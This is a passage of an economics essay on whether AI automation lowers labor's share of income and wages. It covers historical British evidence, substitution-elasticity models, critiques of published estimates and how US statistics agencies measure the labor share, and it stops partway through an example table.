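Slow measured productivity growth does not necessarily mean that technology changed little. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as the part of output growth that increases in labor, capital and land don't explain, weighting each input by its share of income. Sturgill and Giedeman (2016), in *Factor Shares, Economic Growth, and the Industrial Revolution*, point out that technical progress can also change the weights. If a new method lets a factory do with coal and iron what used to take farmland, land matters less to production, and some of the benefit may not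 appear in the usual measure. An interim draft by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) provides some evidence that this happened, attributing much of the faster output growth to a declining role for land in production. This qualifies Crafts's account of how inventive the period was, but it hardly affects the comparison with rapid automation, because it doesn't change how fast output per worker grew.

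Crafts is right, then, that Britain doesn't show rapid automation cutting labor's share. But growth was slow, and if automation affected only a small part of the economy before 1830, a stable labor share is little evidence of what would happen if it affected most of the economy within a decade or two. Crafts says that economists looking for a historical example "must look elsewhere", and that should also apply to economists who want an example of labor's share holding up under rapid automation. Humphries and Weisdorf observe that the recent fall in the US labor share, from 65 to 60 percent, is within the range of the past six centuries. But plagues and land shortages caused some of those earlier swings, so we can learn little from that range about the effects of machines.

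Particular trades are a better precedent for AI than the national average. Handloom weaving mechanized quickly, and Crafts describes the effect of mechanization on some workers as devastating. Labor's national share could remain stable despite these losses because new kinds of work were expanding. Allen's model may also be more useful for a faster-changing economy than for the one he built it to explain. It predicts a pause in wage growth when technology advances faster than investment, and the newer data suggest that technology sped up much less after 1800 than he believed.

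Population growth is another reason for caution about the comparison. Population grew 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 and 1.13 percent a year over the next fifty years. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries such an increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but instead they rose 12 percent. Crafts and Mills (2022) used a model of English population and wages from 1570 to 1850. They found that the rate at which population could grow without lowering wages rose from 0.4 percent a year before 1760 to 1.5 percent afterwards, and that unusual surges in population were largely responsible for the slow growth of real wages. Similarly, wages kept up with output in Allen's model when he removed population growth. On either account, the stagnation of British wages depended partly on a rapidly growing workforce, which many of the countries now adopting AI don't have.

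## Does a falling labor share mean that workers are worse off?

On Crafts's figures, British workers' share of national income held steady for decades while their purchasing power grew slowly. The labor share can also fall while pay rises. The real product wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so if the share falls from 60 percent to 57, the wage still rises as long as output per worker grows by more than about 5.3 percent. Automation usually raises output per worker, so its effect on pay depends on whether that gain outweighs any fall in the labor share.

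### One threshold for the share, another for the wage

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses a production function that separates the two effects:

*Y* = *K*^α × *N*^(1 − α)

*N* = (*H*^ρ + *M*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output. *K* is ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, and α is its share of income. *N* combines *H*, the hours of human work, and *M*, the work that AI does. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between human and AI work. The higher σ is, the more easily firms can replace people with AI.

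Competitive firms pay for an hour of work what the last hour adds to output, which gives:

labor share = (1 − α) × *H*^ρ / (*H*^ρ + *M*^ρ)

When AI gets cheaper, firms use more of it and *M* rises. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so *M*^ρ rises too and the labor share falls. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the labor share rises, because firms still need people to work alongside the AI.

Multiplying the labor share by output per hour gives the wage, *w*:

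*w* = (1 − α) × *K*^α × *H*^(ρ − 1) × *N*^(1 − α − ρ)

More AI raises *N*. If *K* and *H* stay the same, this raises the wage when 1 − α − ρ is positive, which happens when σ is below 1/α. With α at one-third, AI lowers the wage only if σ is above 3. If σ is between 1 and 3, AI lowers the labor share but raises the wage.

Suppose α is one-third, AI accounts for a fifth of the value of the combined work, and output per worker starts at 100. The amount of AI work then doubles.

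| | Output per worker | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 53.3% | 53.3 |
| After, σ = 0.5 | 107.3 | 59.3% | 63.6 |
| After, σ = 2 | 111.2 | 49.3% | 54.8 |
| After, σ = 5 | 112.2 | 46.4% | 52.1 |

With σ at 2, the labor share falls by 4 percentage points and the wage rises by 2.7 percent. With σ at 5, the labor share falls by 7 percentage points and the wage falls by 2.3 percent, even though output grows slightly more. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart from output growth alone.

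Yango considers a fall in wages unlikely, because published estimates of σ are well below 3. Most of the ones Yango cites are between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3. But most are also below 1, which counts against Yango's other conclusion, that AI lowers the labor share. These estimates measure how easily capital in general replaces labor, and come from studies published between 2008 and 2021, before AI could do much office work. Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce and sets σ at 2, which is a cautious choice for predicting wages but not for predicting the labor share.

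The case in which both fall also depends on *K* staying fixed. Over time, firms would add buildings and vehicles, which would raise the wage. If they could get as much ordinary capital as they wanted at an unchanged rental price, cheaper AI would always raise the wage in this model, because competition would force firms to pass on the savings and labor would be the only input in limited supply.

### Cheaper machines and newly automated tasks

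AI can also take over tasks that only people could do before, which has a different effect from making existing machines cheaper. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) gives this formula for the private economy:

labor share = 1 − *I* × *c*^(1 − σ)

Here *I* is the fraction of tasks that machines do, *c* is the cost of machine work, and σ measures substitution between tasks. A fall in *c* lowers the labor share only if σ is above 1, as in Yango's model, but a rise in *I* lowers it at any value of σ. So AI could lower the labor share even if the low estimates of σ are right.

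More capital doesn't guarantee rising wages. *Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu 2024) proves that more capital never lowers wages in a competitive economy as long as technology stays the same, because each worker has more equipment. But more capital also makes it worthwhile to automate more tasks, and if firms automate enough in response, wages fall. In a version of the model with long-run growth, wages eventually keep rising, but a higher saving rate lowers them at first and can slow their growth later. In Allen's account of Britain, technology didn't respond to capital in this way, and more investment ended the pause in wage growth.

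### Is labor's share too high?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further than Yango. They estimate that labor's share in twelve industrialized countries is above the level that would maximize wages, and that further automation would therefore lower the share and raise average pay. The countries are the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine others in Europe.

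Autor and Kausik imagine a set of technologies, each with its own labor share, λ. The wage is λ times output per hour. A technology with a higher λ gives workers a larger share of output but may produce less. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the λ with the highest wage depends only on *k*, the amount of capital per hour of work.

They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the US labor share, say from 60 percent to 59.4 percent, raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. The share fell by about 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, which would have added about 0.24 percentage points to annual wage growth. From this they estimate that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth. They also estimate that a slight rise in the labor share after 1995 slowed wage growth in the other eleven countries.

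If output had stayed the same, the falling share would have cut US wage growth by 0.1 points a year. The positive result therefore depends entirely on how much extra output the model attributes to the lower share, and that depends on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. This is easiest to see when σ equals 1, close to their US estimate of 0.92. A 1 percent rise in the labor share then changes the wage by this percentage:

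1 − λ × ln *k*

If the labor share is 60 percent and there is $200 of capital per hour of work (*k*), the natural logarithm of *k* is 5.3 and the result is −2.2, close to what Autor and Kausik report. The wage-maximizing labor share would be 1/5.3, or 19 percent. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, *k* is 0.2 and its logarithm is −1.6. The result becomes +2.0 and the wage-maximizing share would be 100 percent, although only the unit of measurement has changed.

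Cantore and Levine (2011) explain in *Getting Normalization Right* that the "share" parameters in production functions of this family depend on the choice of units, so economists cannot estimate them meaningfully without fixing those units. When the labor share is constant, a change of units only rescales the productivity term. But Autor and Kausik compare technologies with different labor shares while holding productivity constant, so the rescaling doesn't cancel out. Their regression doesn't solve this, because it estimates only the curvature of the relationship between the labor share and output, and takes the share's main effect from the formula. Re-estimating the regression in other units would change the curvature too, but nothing in the method would restore the original answer.

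This objection doesn't affect the theorem, which applies to any given set of technologies. But the 16 percent figure and the claim that labor's share is too high in all twelve countries have little support without a reason to use dollars rather than thousands of dollars as the unit. In Yango's baseline, a 1 percent fall in the labor share goes with a wage increase of about 0.3 percent, a seventh of Autor and Kausik's estimate.

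Market power is a separate difficulty, which Autor and Kausik acknowledge. If the labor share falls because dominant firms raise their prices or hold down pay, no better technology raises output, so wages fall. Suppose the share drops from 60 percent to 57 for this reason and output per hour doesn't change. The wage falls 5 percent, whereas under Autor and Kausik's US estimate it would rise by about 12 percent. The 16 percent figure is calculated as if technology or investment had caused the whole US decline, although Autor and Kausik list market structure and weaker unions among the leading explanations. Yango's firms have some market power, but their markup over cost stays at about 11 percent, so it can't explain a change in the labor share.

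Neither model includes the cost to workers of changing jobs. Autor and Kausik compare two labor shares but leave out the transition between them, when a displaced worker may be unemployed or retraining. Yango makes it costly for firms to change their investment quickly, but treats every hour of human work as identical and earning the same wage. In either model, a displaced handloom weaver would immediately move to another trade at the going wage. Autor and Kausik do warn that average wages could rise while wages in some sectors fall, and that a lower labor share would increase inequality because so few people own much capital.

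### Bargaining power, politics and ownership

A falling labor share could be a warning even while wages rise, if it shows that workers are losing the power to claim future gains. The economist Jared Bernstein points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that before 2000 the US share tended to rise when unemployment was low, because workers could push for higher pay, but that more recently it has fallen despite low unemployment. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) similarly treats the share as a sign of whether workers or employers have more bargaining power.

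The timing suggests that workers may have lost bargaining power, but automation could produce the same pattern without any such loss. Better evidence would be a fall in pay relative to what workers add to output, measured among workers doing the same tasks at the same firms, which the labor share alone can't show.

The political argument doesn't depend on what caused the decline. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that if growth goes mostly to owners, the economy will get richer while its tax base and the political constituency for growth expand much more slowly. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek influence over their regulators. Autor and Kausik compare this with mineral-rich countries, many of which have low labor shares, wide gaps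 in wealth and little democracy. They also mention Norway, an oil-rich democracy that puts its oil profits into a public fund. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so the comparison suggests institutions matter at least as much as the labor share.

Workers who own shares gain when profits rise, which can offset some of their lost wages, but shareholdings are very unequal. Lincicome (2026), in *Capitalists of the World Aren’t Uniting Against Workers*, says that 62 percent of American workers own equities, often through retirement accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that the poorer half of the population by wealth holds 1.1 percent of these assets. Suppose that this half earns a fifth of all wages. If $100 moved from wages to shareholders, with losses proportional to wages and gains proportional to holdings, the poorer half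 would lose $20 and get back $1.10. The Federal Reserve's category omits shares held through workplace pension plans, so this half's true percentage is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to make up the loss.

Lincicome's explanation also makes the decline sound more worrying than he intends. He blames regulation and the rising cost of employer health insurance, which discourage firms from hiring and firing. Workers then change jobs less often and employers compete for them less, which lowers wages. If he is right, the labor share is falling because workers have lost bargaining power, even though the government rather than corporate greed is responsible.

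### The case for watching pay instead

In Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026), Alex Tabarrok argues against worrying about the decline in labor's share. Total real compensation in the United States is higher than ever and, outside recessions, has grown at a fairly steady rate while the labor share has declined. The share reached local peaks in the recessions of 2008 and 2020 because total income fell more than compensation did, but workers were not better off in those years.

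Tabarrok concedes that workers would have earned more if output had grown as much and labor's share had stayed constant. But he dismisses the comparison because more productive capital may have produced the growth. His objection is fair if technology lowered the share, but if market power lowered it, output didn't depend on the decline and the comparison is valid. Tabarrok claims only that the data are consistent with the technology explanation, and they are also consistent with market power.

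Governments can also tax owners and compensate workers. In the example with σ at 5, each worker loses 1.2 while owners gain 13.4 per worker, so a 9 percent tax on the owners' gain would cover the loss, before allowing for the cost of the new machines. This is a strong argument that automation need not make workers poorer, but it requires a government willing to impose the tax. People who worry about owners' political influence doubt that governments would be willing.

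Some income outside the labor share goes to governments and households. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, finds that between early 2015 and early 2026 US wages and salaries rose 68 percent before adjusting for inflation, while taxes on production and imports rose 87 percent. Net rental income, part of which the national accounts attribute to people living in their own homes, rose 92 percent, though tenants gain nothing from homeowners' rental income. Dividends and interest rose only 52 percent, and Long infers that shareholders were not taking a growing share. But shareholders also own the profits that companies kept, which rose 168 percent, and usually benefit from them through higher share prices.

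In a model by Long's colleagues at ITIF (2026), the labor share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent in a single year to shrink US tax revenue. Economic growth would then restore the lost revenue by the following year unless the share kept falling. This eases concern about a collapse in revenue more than concern about compensating workers, because revenue could stay above its starting level and still grow much more slowly than the economy, just when more people needed help.

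### A steady share with stagnant pay

Wages can barely grow even when the labor share is steady, as they have in Britain. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS 2024), the UK's labor share has been fairly stable since 2001. Yet Thwaites (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, calculates that real wages rose just 2.2 percent over the 16 years to the end of 2023. The main reason is that output per worker rose only 4.2 percent. It had grown 1.7 percent a year in the previous ten years, which would have added up to 31 percent over 16 years. Slow growth held down British wages far more than most plausible declines in the labor share would have.

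Relative prices can also hold back pay, as they did in Britain before 1840. In 2022, the prices of imported energy and other commodities rose much faster than the prices of British exports. Thwaites notes that this made Britain poorer even though its firms had not necessarily become less productive. The Resolution Foundation's *Dead-end relationship?* attributes much of an earlier gap between British pay and output to a similar divergence between consumer and producer prices.

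Even when labor's share of income is steady, less of it may go to wages. The Resolution Foundation found that British employers had put more of their spending on workers into pensions, so the share going to wages fell while the labor share held steady. Part of the pension money covered shortfalls in old pension funds. Thwaites's figures imply that these payments came to about 2 percent of the wage bill in recent years. They count as compensation for today's workers, although they fund pensions that employers had already promised.

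## Has the US labor share fallen, and on which definition?

Unlike Britain's, the official US labor share is at a record low. American workers received 52.7 percent of the value of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026), just below the 52.8 percent the bureau reported in *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). The series begins in 1947 and, on Axios's chart, peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960.

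The record started a dispute about how to interpret the figure. The most detailed objection comes from DiSalvo and York, two economists at the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, they calculate that workers' pay makes up 68.3 percent of net income, about the same as in the late 1940s. The two sides agree on how much workers were paid, but they divide it by different totals. Labor's share has fallen since 2000 on all the main definitions, though by very different amounts. The evidence that AI has lowered it is much weaker.

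### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) starts with GDP and removes the output of government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms. The rest, nonfarm business, was about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. Giandrea and Sprague (2017), in *Estimating the US labor share*, explain that statisticians value the output of government and nonprofits largely by what they pay their staff, which pushes labor's share there toward 100 percent whatever happens in the economy. BLS excludes farms because their income is too volatile. Removing households takes out the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which involves almost no paid work.

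The BLS then takes employees' total pay, including benefits, from the national accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles these pay figures mainly from a count of employers' payrolls. The count arrives five months after a quarter ends, so the BEA estimates the latest quarters from a smaller monthly survey.

Business owners are harder to deal with, because proprietors' income mixes pay for work with a return on capital. The BLS assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as the average employee in the sector:

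proprietors' pay = proprietors' hours × (employees' pay / employees' hours)

labor share = (employees' pay + proprietors' pay) / output in current dollars

Suppose employees work 100 hours for $5,000, the self-employed work 10 hours, and output is worth $10,000. The BLS assumes the self-employed earn the same $50 an hour as employees, or $500 in total, so the labor share is 55 percent. It would still be 55 percent if the self-employed had actually earned only $300.

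This ratio also mixes two sets of accounts. Pay comes from gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up what everyone earned, while output comes from GDP, which adds up what everyone spent on final goods and services. The two totals should be equal but never quite are, because they come from different data. If the BEA raised its estimate of output by 1 percent and left its estimate of income unchanged, the labor share would drop by half a percentage point.

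The mismatch doesn't explain the record low. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), real GDI grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter and real GDP at 1.5 percent, so using income as the denominator would have made the share fall slightly more. Employees' pay as a share of GDI, which avoids the mismatch, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

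### How firm is the latest figure?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) often revises its estimates of the labor share. Its first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1 percent, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. By June the estimate was 53.7 percent (Quartz, 2026). The BLS revised its second-quarter estimate less, from 52.9 percent in August (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) to 52.8 percent in September.

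The BEA's annual update at the end of September seems to have mattered more. The labor share equals unit labor cost, which is pay per unit of output, divided by the output deflator. In the September release, unit labor cost had risen 1.4 percent over the year to the second quarter and the output deflator 5.0 percent, which implies that the labor share fell 3.4 percent, or nearly 2 percentage points. By November, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, showed a fall of only 1.8 percent over the same four quarters, about half the earlier figure. The level was still a record low, so the update had probably lowered the share for 2025 as well.

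Figures from old publications are an even worse baseline. Giandrea and Sprague's 2017 article gave a labor share of 58.4 percent for the third quarter of 2016, but on the current series the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Subtracting today's figure from theirs will probably exaggerate the decline.

Most of the fall in the September figures came from businesses raising prices faster than pay, which doesn't look much like automation. Over the year to the second quarter, hourly pay rose 3.7 percent, output per hour 2.2 percent, and the output deflator 5 percent. If the deflator had risen by 2 percent instead, the labor share would have slipped by about a quarter of a percentage point. The third quarter fits automation better, since output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and hourly pay at 2.8 percent. But the first estimate of that productivity growth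 was 3.6 percent, and a single quarter is weak evidence either way.

### Gross income, net income and taxes

In the second quarter of 2026, 50.4 cents of every dollar of GDI went to employees as pay and benefits, according to DiSalvo and York. Owners of capital received nearly 17 cents as interest, rent and profits after corporate tax, and proprietors received 6.7 cents. Depreciation accounted for nearly 17 cents and corporate income tax for 2.8 cents. Another 7.0 cents went to taxes on production and imports, which include sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs.

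DiSalvo and York then remove depreciation and the two kinds of tax, because no household receives this money. Employees' pay stays at about $16.2 trillion a year throughout, but its share rises by 18 percentage points:

| Denominator | Cents left of each dollar | Employees' share |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic income | 100 | 50.4% |
| Minus depreciation | about 84 | about 60% |
| Minus taxes on production and imports | about 77 | about 66% |
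| Minus corporate income tax | about 74 | 68.3% |

Removing depreciation makes sense for measuring who gets the income that people can spend, since neither workers nor owners can spend money that replaces worn-out machines. Giandrea and Sprague prefer gross output for judging whether pay keeps up with productivity. The last row of the table is harder to defend because it takes out the tax on owners' profits but leaves in the income and payroll taxes on workers' pay. If both groups' incomes are measured before their own taxes, employees get about 66 percent.

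Subtracting depreciation from the denominator raises the labor share a great deal but changes its trend much less. *labor share research*, an online repository of calculations from the national accounts, puts employees' pay at 58.4 percent of gross domestic income (GDI) in 1970 and 51.9 percent in 2024. Depreciation rose from 12.8 to 16.5 percent of GDI over the same period. Subtracting it from GDI gives labor shares of 67.0 and 62.2 percent, a fall of 4.8 percentage points rather than 6.5, so heavier depreciation accounts for about a quarter of the fall in the gross share.

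DiSalvo and York also argue that the net share has made a "round trip", from about 69 percent in the late 1940s to 75 percent in the 1970s and back to 68.3 percent. This comparison is misleading because it counts only employees. Proprietors' income was about 18 percent of net income in the late 1940s, when far more Americans farmed, and is 9.1 percent now. DiSalvo and York themselves cite research that most proprietors' income is pay for work. If two-thirds of it is pay for work, labor's share of net income fell from about 81 percent in the late 1940s to about 74 percent today. Much of the rise before the 1970s occurred because farmers and their children took jobs and their earnings began to count as employees' pay.

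Their figures also show a decline in labor's share since 2000. Capital's share of net income rose from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent, and because proprietors' share was roughly stable, employees' share must have fallen by 5 to 6 percentage points. Lower corporate taxes explain part of the shift, since the measure counts profits after tax. The largest rise in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021, before companies could have been using generative AI on any scale.

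### Tariffs in the denominator

Tariffs count as part of the value of business output, so they can lower the BLS share without any money moving from workers to owners. Suppose that businesses pay $53 in wages and $7 in taxes on production and imports, and keep $40. The government then collects another $1 in tariffs. The effect depends on who bears the cost:

| | BLS-style share | Share excluding these taxes |
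|---|---|---|
| Before the tariff | 53.0% | 57.0% |
| Customers pay through higher prices | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Businesses pay out of profits | 53.0% | 57.6% |

If customers pay the tariff, the BLS share falls although wages and profits are unchanged. The share that excludes such taxes is the better guide to how workers and owners divide what they receive. But if businesses absorb a tariff while finding ways to spend less on labor, the two effects can cancel out and leave this share looking stable.

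*AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, tracks the labor share in private nonfarm business. In his series, the share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022 but did not decline between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. Prakken argues that AI has not yet begun to lower the share. He expects that it eventually will, and calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" that companies are adopting AI agents.

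Over a longer period, these taxes have had a fairly small effect. On Long's figures for 2015 to 2026, the taxes would take about 0.7 cents less of each dollar of GDI if they had grown only as fast as wages. The extra tax would have lowered the BLS share by only about half a percentage point in eleven years, even if all of it fell on nonfarm business.

Prakken's series also stops just before the sharpest recent drop, when the BLS share fell from 53.7 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter. To cause that drop by themselves, taxes on production and imports would have had to rise by nearly a fifth in three months, adding about $420 billion a year to the value of output. Corporate profits did rise that quarter, by $400.9 billion at an annual rate, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Prakken's measure therefore probably fell too, although the timing suggests a surge in prices and profits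 more than a sudden effect of AI.

### Proprietors and owner-managers

The assumption that the self-employed earn the average employee's hourly pay has sometimes given impossible results. Giandrea and Sprague acknowledge that for 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, the pay the BLS credited to proprietors exceeded their entire income, which implied that their shops, tools and vehicles earned negative income. Overestimating the labor share in the 1980s makes its later fall look bigger.

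Since then the error has probably reversed. DiSalvo and York estimate that the BLS method counted less than a fifth of proprietors' income as a return on capital in 1990 and counts about half today. Proprietors' income equals nearly 9 percent of nonfarm business output. If the BLS still counted four-fifths of it as pay, the current labor share would be about 55 percent instead of 52.7.

Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found a similar effect in 2013, attributing about a third of the decline to this assumption. After correcting for it, they still found a fall of a little over 4 percentage points between 1948–87 and 2010–12, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*. Giandrea and his BLS colleague Jay Stewart instead assigned the self-employed the pay of corporate employees in the same occupations. This raised the share by about half a point in the early 1980s and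 by almost nothing in recent years, which would make the decline slightly larger. But this method doesn't use proprietors' actual earnings, so it can't show whether they now receive more of their income as a return on capital.

AI could make this assumption misleading in the other direction. Suppose a company lays off a copywriter, who then freelances full-time and earns $15,000 a year. If the average employee earns $50 an hour, the BLS credits the copywriter with $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work, so much of the lost pay would not show up as a fall in the labor share. Layoffs of low-paid employees would also raise average hourly pay, and therefore the amount the BLS credits to all self-employed people.

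Looking only at corporations avoids having to guess what proprietors earn, but corporate owners can still relabel their pay as profit. An ordinary American corporation pays tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. A "pass-through" business pays no corporate income tax, and its owners report its profits on their personal tax returns. The 1986 tax reform made pass-throughs much more attractive. The pass-through form most like an ordinary corporation is the S corporation. In 2017, a high-income owner who also ran the business paid 39.6 percent on an S corporation's profits and at least 43.4 percent on money taken out of an ordinary corporation.

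Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, used tax records to study 183,000 firms that switched to S corporation status. Payments to labor immediately fell by more than 2 percent of sales, and profits rose by the same amount. It is very unlikely that a new technology reached each firm in the same year it changed its tax status, so the owners were almost certainly reporting their wages as profit. Large firms did this less, and after adjusting for firm size, Smith and colleagues estimate that S corporations reported $99 billion of pay as profit in 2017.

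They also counted the growth in partnerships since 1986 as corporate growth. Partnerships include many law firms, consultancies and investment funds, which spend relatively little on equipment, so including them raises labor's share. With both corrections, labor's share of corporate output fell from 62.9 percent in 1978 to 59.5 percent in 2017, rather than to the 57.9 percent in the official data. The corrections remove 32 percent of the decline, or between about a quarter and two-fifths under other assumptions. All of the remaining decline came after the early 2000s.

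That third doesn't apply directly to the BLS figure, which already covers partnerships and credits the partners with average hourly pay. But adding the $99 billion would raise the BLS share for 2017 by about 0.7 percentage points. Average pay is also far too low for most partners in a law firm, so the full correction would be larger. Neither correction would change the fall since 2017 much unless owners have kept relabeling more of their pay.

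### How AI spending changes the measured share

Investment in AI can lower the gross labor share much more than the net one, because chips lose value quickly. Suppose an economy has a gross income of $100, of which $50 is pay and $16 is depreciation. New data centers then add $4 a year to gross income, while their chips lose $3 a year in value.

| | Pay / gross income | Pay / income after depreciation |
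|---|---|---|
| Before | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| After | 48.1% | 58.8% |

Labor's gross share falls by nearly 2 percentage points and its net share by 0.7. Owners are only $1 better off, since they need the other $3 to replace the chips. The gap between the two measures won't necessarily widen as companies rely more on computing hardware, because if the hardware becomes much cheaper, the dollar value of depreciation may not grow.

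Net income also depends on how long statisticians assume chips last. If companies buy $300 billion of chips that wear out in three years, the chips lose $100 billion of value a year. If statisticians assume the chips last five years, they record only $60 billion of depreciation a year, and the other $40 billion appears as profit. When investment is growing rapidly, assuming too long a life makes capital's net share look too high.

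A second distortion comes from deciding which spending counts as investment. Suppose a firm sells $100 of services and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to engineers building an AI system for its own use. If statisticians treat the system as a running cost, output is $100 and labor's share is 60 percent. If they treat it as investment, the firm's sales, staff and bank balance are the same, but the system counts as another $10 of output, so output is $110 and labor's share is 54.5 percent.

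US national accounts began to count software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, and revised earlier years to match. In a 2020 article in *Econometrica*, Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng concluded that counting intellectual property as investment explains the entire long-run decline in the US labor share. This change increases measured income, and the accounts credit all of the increase to capital, although the engineers who create the software may eventually receive some of it, for example through company shares.

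This is a serious challenge to the gross figures, but it probably can't explain all of the decline since 2000, because labor's share of net income has also fallen. Net income subtracts depreciation, which should remove most of the effect. Once a firm's software loses $10 in value each year, that loss cancels the $10 of new investment, and labor's share of net income returns to 60 percent.

Under these rules, the way companies buy AI will affect the labor share. Fees paid to a supplier for each query count as an ordinary running cost, while spending by a company to train its own model for long-term use counts as investment. If companies switched $100 billion a year from per-query fees to training their own models, the BLS share would drop by about 0.2 percentage points, even if no one's pay changed.

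### Does the decline survive?

The main corrections reduce the decline but don't eliminate it. The measures below cover different years, so the declines they show are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, nonfarm business | about 63% (late 20th century) | 52.7% (Q3 2026) | about 10 |
| Employees' pay / GDI | 58.4% (1970) | 49.6% (Q3 2026) | 8.8 |
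| Prakken, excluding indirect taxes | 69% (2000) | 61% (2022) | 8 |
| DiSalvo and York, net income | about 75% (1970s) | 68.3% (Q2 2026) | about 7 |
| Smith and colleagues, corporations | 62.9% (1978) | 59.5% (2017) | 3.4 |

Bernstein reaches the same conclusion about owners' relabeled pay. He cites newer work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who helped produce the pass-through estimates and still attribute about a third of the decline to relabeling. Bernstein argues that the rest of the decline shows where the gains from growth are going. According to figures he quotes from the journalist Greg Ip, hourly wages rose 3 percent after inflation between the end of 2019 and 2026, while profits rose 50 percent.

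Profits are useful evidence here. The national accounts calculate them after subtracting depreciation and taxes on production, so heavier depreciation or higher tariffs can't inflate them if depreciation is estimated correctly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that among nonfinancial corporations, which exclude unincorporated businesses, profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labor cost per unit fell 0.8 percent. JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, quoted by Axios, found that these companies' rate of return on capital rose to a higher level after the pandemic. If companies were only using more capital, total profits would rise but the return on each dollar of capital would not.

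The growth in profits extends well beyond AI companies. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts after-tax profits at 12.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter, up from 10.7 percent in late 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303 percent in computers and electronics and 270 percent in the information industry, but they also rose 590 percent in fossil fuels and more than doubled in retail. Higher energy prices and weaker competition could explain much of this growth without any automation.

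*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published in June on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, put the labor share 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. Before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. The path since 2020 looked more like the older pattern. The share rose sharply, then fell modestly and then stayed flat, so the researchers thought it might need a longer expansion to recover.

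That reading has become less convincing since June, because the flat period has so far ended with the share falling to new lows, more than six years after the pandemic recession. The share could still recover.

The New York Fed researchers also asked whether the economy had shifted toward industries that pay out less of their income as wages. They split the change in the share going to wages and salaries into two parts:

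change in payroll share = changes within industries + effect of shifts between industries

Changes within industries accounted for the whole decline in the labor share from 2019 to 2024, as they had around the two previous recessions. Giandrea and Sprague found something similar for 1997 to 2014, when changes within industries contributed about four times as much as shifts between them. So the decline is not mainly a composition effect like the one that distorted average wages when handloom weavers left their trade.

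Automation, market power and weaker bargaining could all reduce labor's share within an industry, so this finding doesn't identify a cause. The New York Fed used only fourteen broad sectors, so a shift from newspapers to software companies would count as a change within the information industry. Its industry data stop in 2024, before most of the growth in the use of AI agents. In that earlier period, the biggest falls were in mining and in factories making nondurable goods, while employees' share of output in professional and business services rose from 70 to 74 percent. If AI took over office work on a large scale, employees' share in those services should begin to fall.

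Britain and the other rich countries in Autor and Kausik's study have not, as a group, seen a decline in the labor share like that in the United States, which gives some reason to look for American causes. Computers spread through all of these economies, so technology alone is unlikely to explain why the United States differed. But Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, using data from more than 50 countries, attributed about half of a worldwide decline to cheaper investment goods, particularly computers. Comparisons between countries also depend on how each country's accounts treat the self-employed, housing and owners' pay, so accounting may explain some of the difference between the United States and Britain.

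## Can average pay rise while many workers lose ground?

Average pay can rise simply because low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose a company employs ten people, five at $20 an hour and five at $40. The company lays off two of the low-paid employees after AI takes over their work, and nobody else's pay changes. Average pay at the company rises from $30 to $32.50 an hour.

| Measure | Before | After |
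|---|---|---|
| Total hourly pay | $300 | $260 |
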